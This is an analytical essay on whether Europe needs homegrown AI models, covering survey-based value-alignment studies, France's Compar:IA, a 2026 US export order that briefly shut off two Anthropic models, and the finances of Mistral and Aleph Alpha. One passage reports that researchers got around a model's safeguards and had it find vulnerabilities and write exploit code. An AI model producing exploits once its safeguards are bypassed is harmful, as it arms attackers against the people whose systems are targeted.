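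In a newer study that includes European models, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. They compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they divided the gap between the model's answer and the person's by the number of points on the scale and subtracted the result from 1. The agreement score is the average over all questions, so a score of 1 means the model and the person gave the same answer to every question.

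| Model | Developer's country | Agreement with respondents | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.745 | 20.8% |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.708 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.703 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.699 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.611 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0.608 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 0.591 | 12.2% |
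| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | France | 0.584 | 11.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | France | 0.581 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0.581 | 4.6% |

The developer's country predicts very little about a model's score. One Mistral model came second, while another tied for last with GPT-5.5. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, may also have scored well partly because they tend to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anybody's answer.

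On average, the ten models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians. The 0.09-point gap between the two was wider than that between any income, education or religious groups. Richer, better-educated and less religious people were also closer to the models, and Muslims were the furthest of any social group. Wightman and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across models, so switching from Claude to Mistral would not obviously help a Bulgarian who feels that chatbots don't share Bulgarian views.

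Mistral's models don't stand out in tests of party politics either, though they may lean slightly further left. Its Mixtral model was the most left-leaning of the six models that gave stable answers in Weeber and colleagues' tests. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral Large and four American models were all most accurate at predicting the votes of left-leaning and centrist groups in the European Parliament. The paper treats this as a left-of-centre bias, but those groups may just vote more predictably.

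Few such tests have been run on European models, and most of those were on Mistral. Of these studies, only Buyl's covers Teuken and none covers EuroLLM. So the publicly funded projects, which have made the strongest claims about European values, have been tested the least.

### Compar:IA and French preferences

If post-training matters most, collecting Europeans' preferences is a more direct remedy than collecting their websites. France's culture ministry does this with Compar:IA, which it runs with the state's digital directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe the site in *compar:IA* (2026). Visitors can type in any question without an account and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation and vote for the better model, after which the site reveals the models' names and estimates how much energy they used.

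The site opened in October 2024. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes. Of the prompts, 89% were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in a well-known American collection of chatbot conversations. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts 137,293 French votes with a clear winner in the data the ministry had published by July 2026.

It is hard to say how much developers have used the data. By early 2026, 778 people had asked for access on Hugging Face. Only 25 answered a survey about what they did with it, and eight of them said they had trained models. Termignon and colleagues thank AI laboratories for reusing the data, sometimes without saying so publicly, but don't name a commercial model trained on it. The licences also limit its use, because developers may analyse the answers of proprietary models and some open-weight ones but may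 not train on those answers.

It is also unclear whether the votes reveal much about French values. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of prompts, and politics and government for 6%. The ministry doesn't ask voters their age, job or education, and it expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through a digital-skills course in 2026. Visitors may also prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or full of emojis. Training a model on these votes might make it better at helping French students with homework without bringing its opinions closer to those of French people.

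Above all, the data are open to everyone under the same licences. If they do make a model better at predicting what French people want, Google can use them as easily as Mistral can.

### What would count as European

Article 2 of the EU's founding treaty lists human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights as the EU's values. Hardly any Western developer would reject these values, so they give no reason to prefer a European model. A more specific list, covering abortion, religion in schools or immigration, would distinguish models, but Swedes would disagree with Bulgarians about it, and many Swedes would disagree with their neighbours. Nobody making the values argument has yet offered a list that most Europeans would accept and that would exclude American models.

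The measurements are also open to doubt. Only six of the 15 models Weeber tested passed at least half of the checks on whether their answers stayed stable when questions were reworded. Wightman and colleagues asked their questions only in English and, to compare the models fairly, dropped eight that at least one model never answered. Most of those eight were about controversial topics or particular institutions, where differences in values would probably show most. A model's survey answers also may not predict what it writes when asked to draft a speech or explain the French Revolution.

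Valette objects more broadly that this research reduces culture to moral values. UNESCO's 1982 definition also includes arts and letters, ways of life, traditions and beliefs. A model could match the average Dane's answers to every question about values and still answer questions about Danish novels poorly. This is a fair objection to the surveys above, and it allows a better argument for homegrown models, based on how well they answer questions about a culture rather than on the values in their answers, though that argument would need separate tests.

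Valette criticises American models, which he says reproduce North American biases, sometimes to the point of caricature. He cites a study by Anthropic researchers in which a model estimated that 73.9% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults unacceptable. The survey figure was about 31%, roughly the same as for Americans. But he doesn't want a separate model for every culture, because he fears that ever more localised models would help fragment societies. He would prefer a minimum of values that everyone can share.

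Defenders of the values argument can reply that even small leanings matter when millions of people use the same model. Tao and colleagues point out that people who write with a chatbot's help may take on some of its opinions, and that small effects on individuals can together change the wider culture. Buyl and colleagues warn that a dominant model could shift the ideological centre of the texts a society produces. They suggest that governments might therefore encourage homegrown models, particularly where people speak languages with little training text.

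This is the strongest form of the values argument, because it doesn't depend on American models having very different values from Europeans today. But it mainly supports having several models, since Mistral's leanings would spread in the same way if everyone in Europe used it.

The present closeness between GPT models and the Nordic countries also results from choices by American companies, and those companies can choose differently. Valette notes that American AI firms followed diversity and inclusion policies until Donald Trump's election and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have since condemned those policies, and he asks what comes next.

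## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and dependence on American suppliers

The control argument starts from the fact that customers of a closed model never hold a copy of it. They send text to the computers of the developer, or of a cloud company that resells the model, and get an answer back. The owner can therefore raise the price, forbid certain uses or retire a version that somebody has built a product on, and customers who don't accept the change can only leave.

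Lehmhaus raised the danger in 2021, citing Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 as an example. A much better example emerged five years later.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

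The order was a response to a security concern unrelated to Europe. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could do the same. Kahn also reported that some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Trump administration since February over military uses of its models. If they were right, European customers lost access to the model because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

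According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported the return. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners. Some American organisations got it back after 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay, presumably for Mythos 5.

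Fable 5 also returned on different terms. Anthropic had added a filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. From 8 July, subscribers needed usage credits to run the model. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

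The control claim therefore describes something that has happened, although Anthropic, the models' owner, fought the order. No contract with Anthropic would have kept a European customer connected. The damage was probably modest, because the models had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A company that had just moved its work to Fable 5 could move it back. The loss would have been more serious for a team defending a power grid against attackers with comparable tools.

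### What the French council drew from it

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, responded the same month with *Dependence Day?* (2026). The paper describes the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", a remote shutdown that Europeans had often discussed as a threat. It cites two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. The Council considers a long, large-scale cutoff of ordinary office software or cloud hosting unlikely, but it believes the US government now treats the best models as strategic assets and grants access to them conditionally.

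The recommendations are mostly industrial. The Council wanted public buyers to prefer European suppliers and large European companies to create more demand for them. It also wanted Europe to reserve some of its publicly funded computing power for frontier research and to recruit the foreign developers whom the American restrictions had unsettled. It warned that hosting an American service on French soil would not stop the American government from having it switched off, a point often missing from French announcements about new data centres.

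None of the note's twelve numbered points concerns language or culture. The closest is half a sentence on bias, where the Council says that researchers need access to training data to reduce it. Less than two years earlier, at Villers-Cotterêts, the culture ministry had warned of "hegemonic suffocation" by English. Faced with an actual cutoff, a French public body made its entire case for European models without that argument, and the case doesn't seem weaker as a result.

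### How France has backed Mistral

The Council wrote that developers have very few chances to work at the frontier in France, and named Mistral and AMI Labs as the notable exceptions. The French state has supported Mistral as an investor, a customer and a promoter. The public investment bank Bpifrance bought shares in the company's first funding round in 2023. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models. Macron told television viewers in February 2025 to download the company's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT, and he has since promoted Mistral abroad as Europe's sovereign choice.

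The Caisse des Dépôts, a large public financial institution, announced a partnership with Mistral on 4 May 2026. It covers AI tools, services, expertise and computing capacity, and is intended to lead to large-scale deployment. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, saw the partnership as an example of the company turning a weakness into a selling point. Mistral's models are less powerful than the leaders', so it competes on integration, local installation and control of data. That seems right, and it means the state is buying a service as well as subsidising a national champion.

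Private investors have put far more money into Mistral than the state is known to have. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) opens with 655 million euros that the government had just announced, but that money was for AI investment in general, not for Mistral specifically. In September 2026 Mistral raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. A few months earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars, around forty times as much.

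### What is homegrown about it

The South Korean company Samsung led that round. American venture funds, including Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, led earlier ones. The large European exception is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which invested 1.3 billion euros in 2025 and took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software vendor Kilo. Kilo also notes that Mistral still sells its models through the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

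The processors that models run on are also mostly American. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said at a conference in Aspen on 8 June, four days before the suspension (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He described Mistral's aim as getting control where it could.

These dependencies could cause harm at quite different speeds. If Amazon stopped reselling Mistral's models tomorrow, Mistral would lose some customers. If the United States blocked chip sales to France, the processors already in French data centres would keep working, but France would fall behind over the following years as rivals bought better ones. Neither would be as sudden as Fable 5 becoming unavailable on a Friday evening. Still, the United States already restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, so it has a way to block such sales. A foreign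 shareholder has less power than Amazon or the US government, unless it can outvote the other shareholders or refuses to invest when the company next needs money.

"Homegrown" describes where a model's developers work and which country's law binds them. This is valuable to customers, but it doesn't make the product independent of the United States, and Mistral's executives don't quite claim that it does. Lacroix told the Aspen audience, "It's not really about not being American," and said the goal was to be a global company that customers see as more neutral. That is quite different from Mensch's remark in 2024 about French and American values.

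Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, from August 2026, says that customers, whether enterprises or countries, should have sovereignty, meaning control over which models they use and where those models run. Mistral lets customers choose whether their data is processed in Europe or the United States, though subcontractors outside the chosen region may still receive some of it. The company plans to have up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, compared with the 50 megawatts of its own that it expected to have by summer 2026.

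In the same announcement, Mistral added a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to its platform. GLM-5.2 beat Mistral Large 3 in French in Hakimov and colleagues' games, and French customers can now use it on European machines under a French contract. This is quite a sensible answer to the worry about being cut off, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted a model shaped by French texts and French taste.

Mistral's next flagship, Large 4, came out in October. The company presented it on the 6th under the nickname "Le Chonk" and said it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4* (2026). In this assessment of its own product, Mistral conceded the lead among open-weight models to Chinese developers and left out closed American models. By 29 October organisations could download the model and run it on their own servers, and Mistral was advertising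 its coding and cyber-defence abilities, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Hakimov and colleagues published in August, too early to test whether Large 4 had caught up in French.

### Aleph Alpha's course

The German start-up Aleph Alpha had a harder time. In 2022 it began releasing its Luminous models, which worked in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. This fell short of Lehmhaus's demand a year earlier that a European AI cover every European language, though a start-up with 28 million euros could hardly have done more.

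In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than 500 million dollars, which economy minister Robert Habeck promoted as a step towards sovereignty in AI. German newspapers later reported that only about 110 million euros of it was equity, and that most of the rest was research funding and promised orders. Even the full sum would have been small compared with what American competitors were spending.

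By September 2024 Andrulis had stopped trying to compete on large models. He told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps governments and firms run AI systems, whoever made the models. It continued to develop small models, including Pharia. Sixteen months earlier he had told the Bundestag that European suppliers would secure Germany's operational independence. The main change since then was the higher cost of staying competitive. The customers he had hoped for wanted control, but they could get much of it without a German model.

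On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses, announced plans to combine. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies of Schwarz Group, the German retail group, intend to put 500 million euros of structured financing into Cohere's next funding round as lead investor. The combined company is to offer its products on Schwarz's cloud, STACKIT. At the time, these plans still needed approval from shareholders and the authorities, and the announcement gave no closing date.

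The new firm would be "anchored in Germany and Canada", but the German money goes into Cohere, which looks like the senior partner, so the merger may only partly satisfy people who wanted a European company. For those worried about losing access to American models, a Canadian supplier is a decent alternative. The order of 12 June applied to two Anthropic models and would not have affected a German ministry using Cohere's models on STACKIT. A future Canadian government could impose its own controls, though few Europeans seem worried about this, and a model running on German machines would be harder to switch off from abroad. Andrulis had also wanted to keep value creation at home, which a merger led from Toronto would at best half achieve.

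This weakens the values argument most. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, spoke of "shared Canadian and German values", by which he meant privacy, security and responsible innovation, but companies in California profess these too. If Canada is close enough, then a supplier's acceptability depended on whether Germans trust its government and had little to do with European culture. The announcement mentions "cultural contexts" once, in a list between local laws and institutional requirements, and does not discuss how well any model handles German.

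### Build or apply

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called European AI crucial for Europe's independence in her annual address of September 2025, according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. A year later she told the European Parliament that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift. The plans accompanying the speech, summarised in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), concern industrial AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, sectors where the Commission thinks Europe has the data.

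Her reasons go beyond a lack of money for laboratories. In August she urged European businesses to make great strides in AI to make up for Europe's lost economic power (The National, 2026). Cheap energy, open trade and American protection had "all disappeared", she said. A factory that delays automation until a European model is available falls behind competitors that automate sooner.

Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers, called a European frontier laboratory wishful thinking in an interview reported on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). He sees Europe's opportunity in applications built on models it buys. In Turin two weeks later, he described software sovereignty as "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally and said that sovereignty belongs in energy (Constantin,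 2026, *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*).

Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay titled "Build or surrender". He argues that Europe already tried this approach with the internet, when it built applications and left the platforms to others, and that it now pays American cloud and software companies more than 260 billion euros a year. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his warning that Europe will get "leftovers" if it stops building frontier models.

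Open-weight models are the obvious option for anyone who wants control without the cost of a frontier laboratory. Mensch grants that people can download such a model, inspect it and run it themselves, but he argues that those who contribute nothing have no say in what comes out next, when, or under which licence. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) quotes him as writing that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." KIberblick, a German site on AI, adds that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash already come with conditions that their makers can change for the next version.

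He is right about the next version, but the copy a ministry already has keeps working and only becomes outdated. How much this matters depends on the task. A three-year-old model can still summarise letters in Finnish. In cybersecurity, where attackers use the newest models they can get, an old copy may be close to useless, and losing access to this kind of model was the main concern in the Council's note. Mensch's argument is therefore strongest for work in which language and culture hardly matter.

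It also applies to his own company, which relies on a Chinese developer's openness to host GLM-5.2. Mistral's customers in turn rely on Mistral's openness, as KIberblick pointed out on 26 October. At that point Mistral had promised the weights of Large 4 for the end of the month, and its launch announcement had named no licence. The weights came out a few days later. But KIberblick argues that for a firm in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, except that it falls under a different legal regime. The site judges sovereignty by the cost of leaving a supplier, which a company can reduce by keeping its software and tests independent of any one model and naming a replacement in advance.

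Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the Cologne translation company DeepL, sided with Mensch. He told Politico that software companies now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. Although his profession gave him more reason than anyone else in the dispute to bring up Europe's languages, the argument Constantin quotes from him is about who captures the value.

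Everyone in this debate also has an interest in its outcome. Mistral wants to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and needs investors to pay for it, so it would benefit greatly if Europe decided to build frontier models. Legora's product depends on models it buys, and the company would gain if governments focused on adoption. During the debate, it raised $550 million at a valuation of $8.8 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*. Von der Leyen has no product to sell, but a strategy of applying AI spares the Commission from financing a race it might lose.

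A comment that VUB, a Brussels university, published after the June suspension calls it impossible for Europe to catch up, first of all because the best models now help to improve themselves. An article in Lawfare proposes a middle course it calls "AI latency," by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but haven't. Europe would keep enough engineers, computing power and experience with open-weight models to produce a "good enough" system if it lost access to the best ones. That would be much cheaper than matching Anthropic, and it would give Mistral and the publicly funded multilingual projects a purpose even if they never reach the frontier. But these skills fade without use, so Europe would have to keep training large models even while it still had that access.
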